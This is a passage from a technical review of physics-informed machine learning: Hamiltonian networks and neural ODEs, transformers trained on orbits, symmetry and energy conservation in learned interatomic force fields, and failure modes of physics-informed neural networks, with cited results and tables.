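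Second-order structure also explained much of the difference for a gyroscope, but the plain neural ODE did best for a pendulum swinging near magnets and for a spinning rotor. Gruver and colleagues suspect that the more structured networks were harder to train on these systems.

### Friction and simulated robots

When the researchers added drag to the pendulums, the unmodified Hamiltonian network fitted the data poorly. SymODEN, which extends that network with a term for outside forces, handled drag well. The neural ODE with second-order structure matched SymODEN with a fraction of the weights and computing time. Velocity is the rate of change of position whether or not energy is lost, so the second-order assumption, unlike energy conservation, still holds under drag.

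They also trained on simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator that includes motors and contact with the ground. The training data were 40,000 three-step trajectories, and the test forecasts ran for 200 steps. Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot and had trouble fitting even the training data. Adding second-order structure to the neural ODE gave clearly the best forecasts.

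### Later comparisons

In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (August 2026), Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe compared a Hamiltonian network with a plain one that had almost the same number of weights, the same training data and the same solver. After 16 swings of a frictionless pendulum, the Hamiltonian network's trajectory error was 15.8 times smaller and its energy error 42 times smaller. The plain network's energy error kept growing, while the Hamiltonian network's levelled off early at about 0.0002.

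This seems to contradict the linear growth that Gruver and colleagues saw in both kinds of network. But if Ĥ stays constant, H can change by at most twice the largest gap between H and Ĥ, once their constant offset is removed. Gruver and colleagues derive this bound but point out that nothing keeps the gap small. In the pendulum test it was small, at most 0.0002 over the region where the trajectories began. Conserving Ĥ probably helps when the network has learned Ĥ accurately everywhere, which is easier for one pendulum with two state variables than for a chain of several links.

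Kemunto and colleagues also report a learning curve, which the 2019 study lacked. With 8 training trajectories, the Hamiltonian network's error on single rates was twice the plain network's. With 16, 32 and 64 trajectories, its error was 3.0, 5.3 and 2.7 times smaller than the plain network's, so building in the physics improved data efficiency at all but the smallest training size.

Neither network had dq/dt = v built in, so second-order structure cannot explain the Hamiltonian network's advantage here. A comparison with a network that predicts only accelerations would settle the matter, but it is missing.

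Evidence from waves and other continuous systems also favours the Hamiltonian. *Hamiltonian Neural PDE Solvers through Functional Approximation* (2025) reports a similar test on the Korteweg–de Vries equation, which describes waves in shallow water. Hamiltonian structure improved accuracy and energy conservation, while training through a differential-equation solver made the forecasts worse. *Frequency-Structured Hamiltonian Neural Network for Multi-Timescale Dynamics* (2026) reports that a model of fast and slow motions also performed better with the Hamiltonian than with an unconstrained neural ODE in its place.

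### Orbits without Newton's law

A network with no built-in mechanics might still learn mechanics from enough data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. They simulated 10 million solar systems and rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, so that a planet's path became a sequence of tokens. The transformer had 109 million weights and learned to predict the next token.

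The model predicted unseen orbits with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was 0.000037, compared with 0.040 for repeating the last position. But accurate orbit predictions do not require Newton's law. Kepler predicted the planets' positions accurately by fitting ellipses, decades before Newton explained their orbits with a force.

Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how the transformer adapted to new tasks. They built 100 small data sets in which the answer was a simple function of the Newtonian state, meaning the masses and the relative positions and velocities. They fine-tuned the transformer on each one and, for comparison, trained a small "oracle" model that received the true state directly. If the transformer had organised orbits by their Newtonian state, it should have given similar answers for orbits in nearly the same state across the data sets. Instead,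 it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

Next they fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force,

F = G m₁m₂/r²

and used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula, to describe its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not even include the distance r. The same procedure recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, so the method itself works.

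The gravitational force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but that mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier star, so a transformer cannot infer the force from positions alone. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, which left only the distance to vary. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, but the formula was then m₁·e^(−r), which is still wrong. They contrast this with earlier work in which a graph neural network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits.

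### Ellipses or forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to the rounding. The transformer begins with unrelated internal vectors for neighbouring coordinate values and must learn from data which values are close together. In the model that Vafa and colleagues released, a linear probe could read the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. A network that does not represent distance accurately can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

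Liu and colleagues gave their transformers the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise to the past positions during training, which stopped small errors from building up in long forecasts. They also varied how many past positions each transformer could use. Probes recovered the shape of the ellipse more accurately than the force when the transformer could use 100 positions (R² of about 0.998 versus about 0.9), but recovered the force more accurately when it could use only two (about 0.999 versus about 0.9).

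Simple mechanics explains why. If r₁ and r₂ are two successive positions a short time Δt apart, the next position is approximately

r₃ ≈ 2r₂ − r₁ + a(r₂) Δt²

where a is the acceleration. A network that has only r₁ and r₂ must therefore compute something equivalent to the acceleration. The restriction resembles the second-order structure of Gruver and colleagues, and it likewise contains no law of gravity or energy. It made the transformer easier to interpret but less accurate, because an ellipse fitted to 100 positions is less sensitive to noise than a force estimated from two.

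The evidence for the force comes only from probes, so it is unclear whether the network uses it. The experiment was also simpler than the one it was a response to, because every orbit had the same central mass. If the mass varied, two positions would not be enough, because the same two positions can belong to an orbit around a light star or a heavy one.

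## Rotational symmetry in models of atomic forces

Computing a molecule's energy from quantum mechanics is slow. Chemists usually rely on density functional theory (DFT), whose running time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, and a simulation of moving atoms needs new forces at each of thousands to millions of steps. A learned force field is a network trained on DFT results to replace these calculations. It takes the position and element of every atom and returns the total energy and the force on each atom.

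Rotating a molecule in empty space leaves its energy unchanged and turns every force vector with the molecule, so the energy is invariant under rotation and the forces are equivariant. A network f that predicts forces from atomic positions x is equivariant if f(Rx) = R f(x) for every rotation R. Designers can build this symmetry into the network as a hard constraint, or they can use data augmentation, training on randomly rotated copies of the examples so that the network learns the symmetry approximately. Separately, they must decide whether to compute the forces from the energy or predict them directly.

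### An energy built from distances

Put three identical atoms on a sheet of paper, with A at (0, 0), B at (3, 0) and C at (0, 4). The distances between them are 3, 4 and 5. Let the energy be

E = Σ ½(r − 3)²

summed over the three distances r. A real network would use a trained function in place of this formula. Here E = 0 + 0.5 + 2 = 2.5.

The force on an atom is minus the derivative of E with respect to its position. B is already at the preferred distance from A, so only C pulls on it, and the force on B is (−1.2, 1.6). Turning the sheet a quarter turn anticlockwise moves B to (0, 3) and C to (−4, 0). The distances have not changed, so E is still 2.5. The force on B is now (−1.6, −1.2), which is the original force after the same quarter turn. The forces rotate with the atoms in this way for any E that is a smooth function of the distances, even before training.

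Forces derived from a potential energy are called conservative. They conserve total energy, because whatever the atoms lose in potential energy they gain in kinetic energy. As in a Hamiltonian network, this guarantee covers only the learned energy.

Equivariance alone does not make forces conservative. Suppose a network predicts that atoms A and B attract each other with a force equal to the distance between A and C, and that no force acts on C. These forces rotate correctly because they depend only on distances and directions. Suppose also that A stays fixed, and B and C both start at distance 1 from it. Pulling B out to distance 2 takes 1 unit of work, and moving C out to distance 2 takes none. Letting B return to distance 1 then releases 2 units of energy, and moving C back takes no work. Every atom is back where it started, but the cycle has produced 1 unit of energy.

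### Features with a direction

Most force fields summarise each atom's neighbours within a cutoff distance, and further layers pass these summaries between atoms. A summary that contains only distances leaves out angles, so an atom with two neighbours at distance 1 has the same summary whether the three atoms lie in a straight line or form a right angle.

Adding up the unit arrows towards the neighbours separates these cases, since the sum is zero for the straight line and has length √2 for the right angle. But a flat square of four neighbours and a tetrahedron of four neighbours both give a sum of zero. To separate these, a network can use the second-order feature

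Σ (u uᵀ − I/3)

where u is the unit arrow towards each neighbour and I the identity matrix. This contains five independent numbers, which record how the surroundings are stretched or flattened. It is zero for the tetrahedron and nonzero for the square. In general, a feature of order ℓ has 2ℓ + 1 numbers that rotate together. Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz (2026), in *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, describe such features as the way an equivariant network carries angular information from one layer to the next.

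An equivariant network can use only a restricted set of operations. It may scale a vector or add it to another vector, but it may not apply an ordinary nonlinear function to each component. For example, setting negative components to zero turns the force (−1.2, 1.6) into (0, 1.6), which becomes (−1.6, 0) after a quarter turn counterclockwise. If the force is rotated first, it becomes (−1.6, −1.2), and the same operation turns it into (0, 0). Equivariant networks therefore need specialised operations, which often run less efficiently on standard hardware.

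### What symmetry fixes in the latent variables

In an equivariant network, every latent feature has a known type, such as a scalar, which stays the same when the molecule turns, or a vector, which turns with it. This reduces the ambiguity that affects ordinary autoencoders, because training can't mix a scalar with a vector. It can still mix the scalars with one another, or the vectors with one another, as long as the next layer undoes the mixture. We therefore can't tell from its type alone whether a vector feature represents a local electric field, a direction of strain or a blend of both.

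Most force fields predict an energy for each atom and add these up, but the DFT label is only the total. The atomic energies can therefore remain undetermined, even though they have a name and a unit. In a model of pure water, for example, adding 0.2 units to every oxygen energy and subtracting 0.1 from every hydrogen energy leaves the total unchanged for any arrangement of the molecules. The division among atoms is partly a convention, like the split between uptake and loss in the seed study.

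Without built-in equivariance, hidden features do not have a definite type. In *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) studied PET, a transformer-based force field that learns rotational symmetry through data augmentation. They rotated each input through a grid of orientations and measured what share of each hidden feature behaved as a scalar, a vector or a higher-order quantity. The inputs were pure scalars and vectors, but the hidden layers mixed the orders. The final linear layer filtered out the components of the last hidden layer that the output did not need. The remaining symmetry violation was small, with a median of 10% of the prediction error for energies and 31% for directly predicted forces.

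The filtering works only if the network can produce components of the right order. When Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict an eighth-order component of the electron density, its error stayed flat for 2,000 passes through the data, and it ended up predicting zeros. Supplying input features up to order 4 or 8 solved the problem, but features up to order 2 were not enough.

### How many rotated copies a network needs

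Whether augmentation can replace a built-in symmetry depends on the symmetry. In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) estimated how many copies of one structure a network would need, assuming that the energy changes noticeably over about 0.1 Å (1 ångström, or Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre). Rotations can place a neighbour 4 Å away anywhere on a sphere with an area of about 200 Å², which gives some 20,000 distinct positions. Covering these by augmentation is feasible, especially since a large data set already contains similar groups of atoms in many orientations. Inversion, which reflects every atom through a point, requires only one extra copy.

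Covering every relabelling of 30 identical neighbours with training data would require 30! copies of each example, or about 10³², so nearly all force fields build in permutation symmetry. They also build in translation symmetry, since shifting the whole molecule without rotating it does not change its energy or forces.

There is no simple data augmentation for energy conservation, because it is a condition on the derivatives of the forces. The change in the force on one atom when a second atom moves must equal the change in the force on the second when the first moves. Checking this for every pair of atoms during training takes too much computation.

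### Early evidence and the first scaling test

NequIP, an equivariant force field with higher-order features, became the standard argument for building rotational symmetry into models of atomic forces. Batzner and colleagues introduced it in 2021 as a data-efficient model, and found that error fell faster with additional data for equivariant networks than for others. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that a steeper learning curve does not necessarily mean better accuracy on small data sets, since the curve may start at a higher error. Force fields of that period also typically covered one chemical system at a time, whereas current data sets contain tens of millions of molecules or crystals. With that much data, a network might learn the symmetry without having it built in.

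Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*, tested this on colliding rigid objects, which have the same rotational symmetry as molecules. They simulated 400,000 scenes with 3 to 10 objects each and compared a standard transformer with an equivariant one of similar design. They fitted the test loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights and D the amount of training, measured in tokens (one for each face of each object). Larger exponents mean that the loss falls faster as N or D grows.

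For the standard transformer, α was 0.91 and β was 0.38. For the equivariant one, they were 0.35 and 0.73, so it gained more from longer training and less from extra weights. With the computing budget C split optimally between weights and training, the loss falls as 1/C^0.27 for the standard transformer and as 1/C^0.24 for the equivariant one. These exponents are statistically indistinguishable, but the equivariant network's loss was lower by a factor of about 2 throughout the tested range, from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations.

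In a second experiment, they fixed the computing budget and varied the number of distinct training examples. The equivariant network's advantage grew as examples became scarcer, but augmentation closed the gap when training repeated the same examples thousands of times. This substantially qualifies the usual data-efficiency argument. Rotated copies need no new labels, so a laboratory with few labels and plenty of computing time may not need the built-in symmetry.

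Brehmer and colleagues point out a weakness in their equal-compute comparison. They counted theoretical operations, but two models with the same count could differ by a factor of ten in training time, and their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. Both networks also had some physics built in, because their outputs moved each object as a rigid body. The experiment covered one task and two architectures.

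### Different exponents for different architectures

In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) ran a similar study on actual force fields. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecules with DFT labels, mostly with a single pass through the data. All four predicted forces directly. The table gives the fitted exponents for data (β), weights (α) and computing budget.

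| Network | Built-in geometry | Data | Weights | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing | No rotational symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| EGNN | Vectors | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| eSEN | Features of second order and higher | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

When data are the limiting factor, training on ten times as many molecules cuts the plain network's loss by a factor of about 2 and eSEN's by a factor of about 5.6. In these fits the benefit of symmetry grows with scale, whereas Brehmer and colleagues found a roughly constant factor. The two studies also disagree about how loss scales with the number of weights. The exponent α was larger for the network without symmetry in one study and smaller in the other. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh note that the tasks are not directly comparable.

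The fitted curves also illustrate the warning about slopes. GemNet-OC has a lower loss than eSEN at very small budgets, and eSEN overtakes it only at around 12 × 10¹⁵ operations.

Augmentation did not remove the difference in slope. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the plain network on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. It eventually overfitted without augmentation, but with augmentation it returned to its earlier compute exponent of 0.14, and its gap to eSEN kept widening. They also added five rotated copies of each example to the loss as a symmetry penalty. This made the network slightly more data-efficient, but each step took six times as much compute, and the compute exponent did not change.

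The four architectures differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC has only invariant features, yet it scaled better than EGNN, which has vector features, so how a network combines several atoms at once must matter too. A cleaner comparison is within eSEN, where raising the highest feature order from 2 to 4 improved the compute exponent. The largest models had to fit on one graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because they were unstable in these experiments, and the plain message-passing network may represent models without symmetry poorly.

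### Large models without built-in rotation

The best-known model to drop built-in rotational symmetry is AlphaFold 3 (2024), which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules bound to them. Its predecessor had equivariance built in. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit in an equivariant architecture and used augmentation instead. Others have since applied the approach to forces. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025), for example, uses a general-purpose transformer as the core of a force field. One attraction of the approach is that equivariant networks can be hard to tune and debug.

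Bigi and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on force fields. They scaled PET up to 730 million weights and trained it on three large databases of materials. On Matbench Discovery, a benchmark for identifying stable materials, it had an F1 score of 0.924 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.925 for eSEN. Its error in predicting the heat conduction of crystals was 0.119, compared with 0.170 for eSEN. On a benchmark of small molecules, a PET model with 190 million weights had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven test sets and lower force errors on five.

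These results show that a network can work without built-in rotational symmetry, but the symmetry may still save weights or passes through the data. The eSEN model in the molecular comparison had only 6.5 million weights. PET needed more passes through the data, though each pass took less computation, and Bigi and colleagues estimate from running speeds that the two models needed about the same amount of computation to train. They also averaged PET's materials predictions over a grid of rotations, which mattered mainly for the accuracy of the optimised structures.

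Small violations of symmetry can still change a result qualitatively. Titanium atoms in a perfect body-centred cubic crystal have zero net force by symmetry, although the arrangement is unstable at low temperature. A search for lower energy that starts there gets stuck if it uses an equivariant model. PET's slight asymmetry moved the crystal into a different, more stable structure. This may help in a search for stable materials, but it is a problem when a researcher wants to study the original crystal.

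*Zatom-1* (2026) compares its transformer for molecules and materials with a rotation-equivariant version of the same architecture. On molecular tasks, the equivariant version trained faster and reached higher validation scores. Well-designed equivariance can therefore still help modern architectures.

### Forces without an energy

Computing forces as derivatives of the energy requires an extra backward pass through the network. Several leading force fields instead predict forces directly, which makes simulations two to three times faster. In *The dark side of the forces*, Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2024) examined the consequences of direct prediction in simulations of liquid water.

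They trained two versions of PET on the same data, one with conservative forces and one with direct forces. In a simulation of an isolated system, the temperature of the conservative version fluctuated around its starting value of about 300 K. The direct version heated up by about 7 degrees per picosecond (a trillionth of a second), so it would reach twice the starting temperature in under 50 picoseconds. ORB, a general-purpose direct-force model that had not been trained on this water data, heated up ten times as fast. Yet the direct PET model's force error on test data was only about 30% higher than the conservative model's.

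A thermostat, an algorithm that adjusts the atoms' velocities to hold the temperature at a target, can hide this problem but can introduce other errors. A strong thermostat acting on each atom separately kept the average temperature right but slowed diffusion about fivefold, which cancels the gain in speed. A thermostat acting on all atoms together disturbed the motion less. But with ORB it left the hydrogen atoms 36 degrees too hot and the oxygen atoms 70 degrees too cold, although the average temperature was within 1 degree of the target.

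Bigi and colleagues recommend using both kinds of force. Training can start with direct forces and finish with conservative ones, which takes less time than conservative training from the start. A simulation can use direct forces to move the atoms and apply a correction from the conservative forces every eighth step. The results were almost indistinguishable from those of a fully conservative simulation, and the simulation ran only about 20% slower than one using direct forces alone.

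Models that predict forces directly have improved with scale, but the same group found in 2026 that they often did worse in practical calculations than conservative models with equal or larger test errors. A network therefore loses less by learning rotational symmetry from data than by learning energy conservation, because rotation errors are easy to measure and average away, while conservation errors accumulate over a simulation.

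### Smooth energies

Even conservative forces can fail to conserve energy in a simulation. Suppose the energy formula ignores neighbours beyond 6 Å, and a neighbour still contributes 0.01 units of energy at that distance. When it crosses the cutoff, the potential energy drops by 0.01, but the force has no matching spike to raise the kinetic energy. The total energy therefore changes by 0.01 at every such crossing.

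Computers also advance a simulation in steps of finite length Δt. Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, cite a theorem that bounds the resulting change in energy after a time T:

|E(T) − E(0)| ≤ C Δt² + C_N Δt^N T

The first term is a fluctuation that does not grow with time. The second grows steadily, and its constant C_N depends on the derivatives of the energy up to order N + 1. The energy therefore has to be smooth, with derivatives that stay moderate.

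Fu and colleagues changed one design choice in eSEN at a time and ran simulations of materials and molecules unlike the training data. Limiting each atom to a maximum number of neighbours broke energy conservation, because the list of nearest neighbours can change abruptly. Removing the envelope, a factor that fades each neighbour's contribution to zero at the cutoff, also broke it. Neither failure was apparent from the test errors. On the materials data, the force error was 44.0 millielectronvolts per ångström for the full model, 44.1 with the neighbour limit and 44.7 without the envelope.

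These differences matter for properties that depend on the curvature of the energy, such as how a crystal vibrates and conducts heat. Among models trained on the same materials data, the direct-force model eqV2 scored 0.815 at identifying stable materials, close to eSEN's 0.831. But eqV2's error in predicting heat conduction was 1.68, compared with 0.34 for eSEN. Fu and colleagues found that test error predicted such properties well only among models that conserved energy in simulations.

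Running simulations to check a model is expensive, so Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *From Evaluation to Design*, developed a cheaper test. For each of 485 molecules, they stretched and compressed one bond and calculated the DFT energy and forces at 100 points. The true energy curve is smooth, so any extra dip or kink in a network's curve is an error. Their score is the largest value along the scan of

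|d/dα log(‖ΔF_model‖² / ‖ΔF_DFT‖²)|

where α is the displacement and ΔF the difference between the forces at that point and at the lowest-energy point. The score correlated strongly with stability in simulations.

Liu and colleagues used a test of energy smoothness to improve a transformer with few built-in constraints. They made its selection of nearest neighbours differentiable and its attention vary more gently. The resulting model had low test errors and produced stable simulations, so smoothness does not require rotational equivariance. Because each scan in the test moves two rigid fragments along a line, a good score is necessary but not sufficient for a smooth energy.

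A known formula can help a model handle bonds compressed far beyond its training data. *AceFF* (2026) compares several force fields on the carbon-carbon bond in ethane. At very short distances, the true energy rises steeply because the nuclei repel each other. Two models with an explicit repulsion formula reproduced this rise, and so did one without it. In another model, the energy stopped rising at around 25 electronvolts and then fell, so atoms that got past that point would be pulled together. Ordinary simulations rarely reach such energies.

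### Accurate forces and wrong simulations

A false dip of this kind may not show up in any test error. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, proved that average errors in energy and force can shrink exponentially with the number of atoms even though almost all the arrangements that the simulation samples are wrong. They constructed a smooth learned energy with conservative forces and a false basin in a region that the real system almost never visits, so test data drawn from that system almost never include the region. A simulation that starts in the basin stays there for a time that grows exponentially with the number of atoms. They also proved a version of this result in which the model fits every training example exactly and the simulation starts from one of them.

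A related failure can occur no matter where the simulation starts. The number of arrangements far from the usual ones grows enormously with the number of atoms. If the learned energy of these arrangements is not high enough, a long simulation will spend most of its time in them. Under further assumptions, this can happen even when the model is local and respects all the symmetries, because small errors per atom add up in large systems.

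These are worst-case constructions, and Ananth and Yue stress that they do not imply that any particular force field fails. They also prove that the wrong long-run distribution cannot arise if the learned energy never lies more than a small fixed amount below the true energy, for any arrangement of the atoms. Neither equivariance nor conservation guarantees this condition, but a built-in repulsion formula partly guarantees it for atoms that are very close together.

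## Physical equations in the training loss

Force fields conserve energy when their designers derive every force from one energy function. Many differential equations can't easily be built into a network this way, so researchers often add the equation to the loss as a penalty, like the one on the settling tank's imbalance. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part II)*, called a network trained this way a physics-informed neural network, or PINN.

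### A network that represents one solution

The convection equation describes something that a current carries along at constant speed, such as a patch of warm water in a channel:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

Here u(x, t) is the temperature at position x and time t, measured relative to the average, and β is the speed. In the standard test, the channel is a ring of length 2π and the starting temperature is sin x. The exact solution is sin(x − βt), which is the starting wave shifted by βt.

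A PINN takes the coordinates x and t as inputs and returns the temperature û(x, t). One trained network therefore represents the solution of one problem, and a different speed normally requires new training. Automatic differentiation supplies the derivatives of û, as it did for the Hamiltonian networks. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained on the loss

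L = (1/N_u) Σ [û(xᵢ, 0) − sin xᵢ]²
 + (1/N_f) Σ λ [∂û/∂t + β ∂û/∂x]²
 + (1/N_b) Σ [û(0, tᵢ) − û(2π, tᵢ)]²

The first sum compares the network's output with the starting wave, and the last makes the two ends of the ring match. The bracket in the middle sum is the residual, the amount by which the network violates the equation. Training evaluates it at N_f chosen positions and times, called collocation points. The loss contains no measurements of the solution, so this kind of training needs no labels.

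The drawback is that the physics is a soft constraint, unlike the material law built into the composite networks, and the training loss measures violations only at the collocation points.

### A wrong solution with zero loss

The convection equation is simple enough to show how badly this can go. Multiply the exact solution by a function g of time:

û(x, t) = g(t) · sin(x − βt)

By the product rule, the residual is g′(t) · sin(x − βt), which is zero wherever g is flat. Suppose the collocation points lie at times 0, 0.05, 0.1 and so on up to 1, and that g is 1 and flat at time 0, then falls to 0 before time 0.05 and stays there. All three sums in the loss are then exactly zero, yet û is zero from time 0.05 on, while the true wave keeps travelling round the ring. The residual becomes large between times 0 and 0.05, where the steepness of g must reach at least 20, but the loss has no collocation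 points there.

Langer (2026) proved in *The Ill-Posed Foundations of Physics-Informed Neural Networks and Their Finite-Difference Variants* that this is a general property of the method. For sufficiently wide networks, if any network minimises the loss, then infinitely many do, wherever the collocation points lie, and some of them are arbitrarily far from the true solution. A low loss by itself therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate solution. The theorem doesn't establish which minimiser training will reach, and researchers have disagreed about that.

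### Three explanations for the same failures

Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 50 neurons on the convection equation, with at least ten random starts for each speed. The network worked at low speeds, but above β = 10 its relative error rose to almost 100%, even after they tuned the training settings extensively.

They blamed the loss landscape, meaning the shape of the loss as a function of the weights. Around the trained network, the landscape was smooth at β = 1 and became rugged at higher speeds. Lowering the penalty weight λ made it smoother but led to solutions that violated the equation. To show that the network could represent the right answer, they trained it first on a slow wave and then raised β in steps, starting each time from the previous weights. At β = 30, this reduced the relative error from 90% to 2%.

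Another remedy was to solve for one short time interval after another, keeping the total number of collocation points the same. In one of the harder cases of a reaction-diffusion equation, using intervals of 0.05 reduced the error from 94% to 2.4%. Both remedies leave the architecture unchanged, so they support the view that the failure lies in training, though they don't establish that a rugged loss landscape is the reason.

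Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, traced the failures to rounding. Networks usually run in single precision, which keeps about seven significant digits, compared with about sixteen in double precision. In single precision, the smallest possible increase to a stored 1 is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. L-BFGS, the common optimiser for PINNs, stops when its updates fall below a threshold, usually 1 × 10⁻⁷. Rounding can therefore make it stop before training has converged.

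Xu and colleagues trained a network in single precision from 2,000 random initialisations, and it failed on the convection equation every time. When they continued training a failed network in double precision, the loss fell only slightly further, but the error fell steeply. If a barrier had separated the wrong solution from the right one, the loss would have had to rise first. With double precision from the start, an ordinary PINN solved all four equations commonly used to demonstrate these failures. Xu and colleagues evaluated the residual on a 101 × 101 grid.

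Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, measured the residual both at and between the collocation points. For a convection wave with β = 50, they trained on 400 points inside the domain and tested on 10,000 random ones. The training loss fell smoothly while the test loss stayed large. The residual dipped sharply at the collocation points but was high around them. The optimiser had successfully reduced the training loss, but the network had overfitted to the collocation points.

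If that is right, double precision should also fail when there are few enough points. Andersen and Matsubara tested this on the wave equation, which describes a vibrating string. Xu and colleagues had succeeded in double precision with 10,201 interior points, but the run failed with 144, on a 12 × 12 grid. When Andersen and Matsubara repeated it with a regulariser, an added penalty that discourages overfitting, 144 points were enough.

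Their regulariser penalises both the size and the slope of the residual at each collocation point. A residual that dips to zero at a point and climbs steeply on both sides adds little to the ordinary loss, but a small shift of the dip would leave the point on a steep slope. Penalising the slope therefore favours residuals that stay low around the point. False solutions are still possible, since the function g above could be made even flatter at each collocation time, but they are harder to fit.

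The table gives mean absolute errors relative to the size of the true solution. The points include those on the boundaries and at the starting time. The first two columns of errors come from experiments by Xu and colleagues.

| Equation | Single precision | Double precision | Points | Double precision with slope penalty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 69% | 0.59% | 10,403 | 0.0005% | 800 |
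| Reaction | 98% | 2.7% | 10,403 | 0.0011% | 456 |
| Wave | 27% | 0.80% | 10,504 | 0.038% | 444 |
| Allen–Cahn | 97% | 1.6% | 10,504 | 0.0096% | 4,396 |

The two groups used networks of different sizes, so the last two columns do not isolate the effect of the penalty. The test on 144 points isolates it better, because only the penalty changed. In theory, the penalty roughly doubles the computation in each training step, although training converged in fewer steps.

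Overfitting can also account for much of the earlier evidence. On a grid with 101 times, the function g has to fall from 1 to 0 within a hundredth of the period, so its slope must reach at least 100. On a grid with 12 times, a slope of 11 is enough. A dense grid makes the false solution hard to represent, and a precise optimiser can move past it, as Xu and colleagues observed. On a sparse grid, the false solution can fit as well as the true one, so a more precise optimiser doesn't help. Raising the speed in steps probably works because each stage starts near a correct solution, though this is an inference, since Andersen and Matsubara did not repeat the stepwise training.

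The idea that PINNs overfit also predates this dispute. *On the convergence of PINNs* (2023) proposed ridge regularisation, a penalty on squared weights, to prevent overfitting. Andersen and Matsubara found that this standard penalty made training succeed on the convection problem even in single precision, though more slowly and with a higher test loss than their own penalty.

They still attribute some failures to optimisation, such as those on the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solution develops sharp boundaries between regions. In single precision, with 4,096 interior points, the training and test losses stalled together at a high value, so the network had not fitted even the points it was trained on. Switching to double precision was enough to fix this. Later in the same run the test loss began to rise, and adding the slope penalty gave the best result. They also accept that equations with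 higher derivatives can be hard to optimise. A researcher can tell the two problems apart by computing the residual on fresh points, which needs no labels and takes very little compute.

### Linking the points to one another

The false solution g(t) · sin(x − βt) has zero loss because automatic differentiation computes each slope at a single point. A finite-difference PINN instead estimates the slope from the network's values at neighbouring grid points. Between times 0 and 0.05, the false solution drops from sin x to 0, so the estimated rate of change is −20 sin x. The spatial term is about β cos x, and the two terms cannot cancel at every x, so the loss is not zero.

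Langer proved that if the finite-difference equations have a unique solution, any network that reaches zero loss equals that solution at the grid points, though networks can still differ between those points. In one of Langer's experiments, on an equation with an awkwardly shaped boundary, the finite-difference version found the solution where the ordinary version could fail. However, the finite-difference version needs a grid, and ordinary PINNs are appealing for complicated shapes in large part because they don't.

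Structure can also move from the loss into the architecture. A method from 2025 extracts structure from a trained PINN and rebuilds it into the architecture of a new one. To see why this could help, suppose the true solution is odd, meaning that u(−x) = −u(x). The sum of two neurons

a · tanh(wx + b) + a · tanh(wx − b)

is odd whatever a, w and b are. If the trained weights have roughly settled into such pairs, a new network can share a, w and b within each pair. It then has half as many weights, and the symmetry becomes a hard constraint. The extracted structure is only as reliable as the first network, however. A failed run that returned zero everywhere would also be perfectly odd.

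### Inferring unknown coefficients

Solving a known equation is called the forward problem. PINNs are more useful for inverse problems, in which researchers have some measurements and know the form of the equation but not all its coefficients. The loss then includes a term that compares û with the measurements, and training adjusts the unknown coefficients along with the weights.

If the speed β in the convection equation is unknown, the value that minimises the residual for a given û is

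β = − Σ (∂û/∂t)(∂û/∂x) / Σ (∂û/∂x)²

This is an ordinary least-squares estimate that uses the network's slopes in place of measured ones. It also shows when the data cannot determine β. If the temperature is the same everywhere, ∂û/∂x is zero and any speed fits. Two snapshots taken one unit of time apart are not enough either, because speeds of 1 and 1 + 2π move a sine wave of wavelength 2π to the same place.

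Raissi and colleagues tested a harder case, a fluid flowing past a cylinder and shedding swirls behind it. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the two velocity components u and v and the pressure p. For u the equation is

∂u/∂t + λ₁ (u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y) = −∂p/∂x + λ₂ (∂²u/∂x² + ∂²u/∂y²)

and the one for v is similar. The true coefficients were λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.01, the viscosity. Training used the velocity at 5,000 scattered points in space and time, which was 1% of the simulated data. The network recovered λ₁ with an error of 0.078% and λ₂ with an error of 4.67%. With 1% noise on the velocities, the errors were 0.17% and 5.70%.

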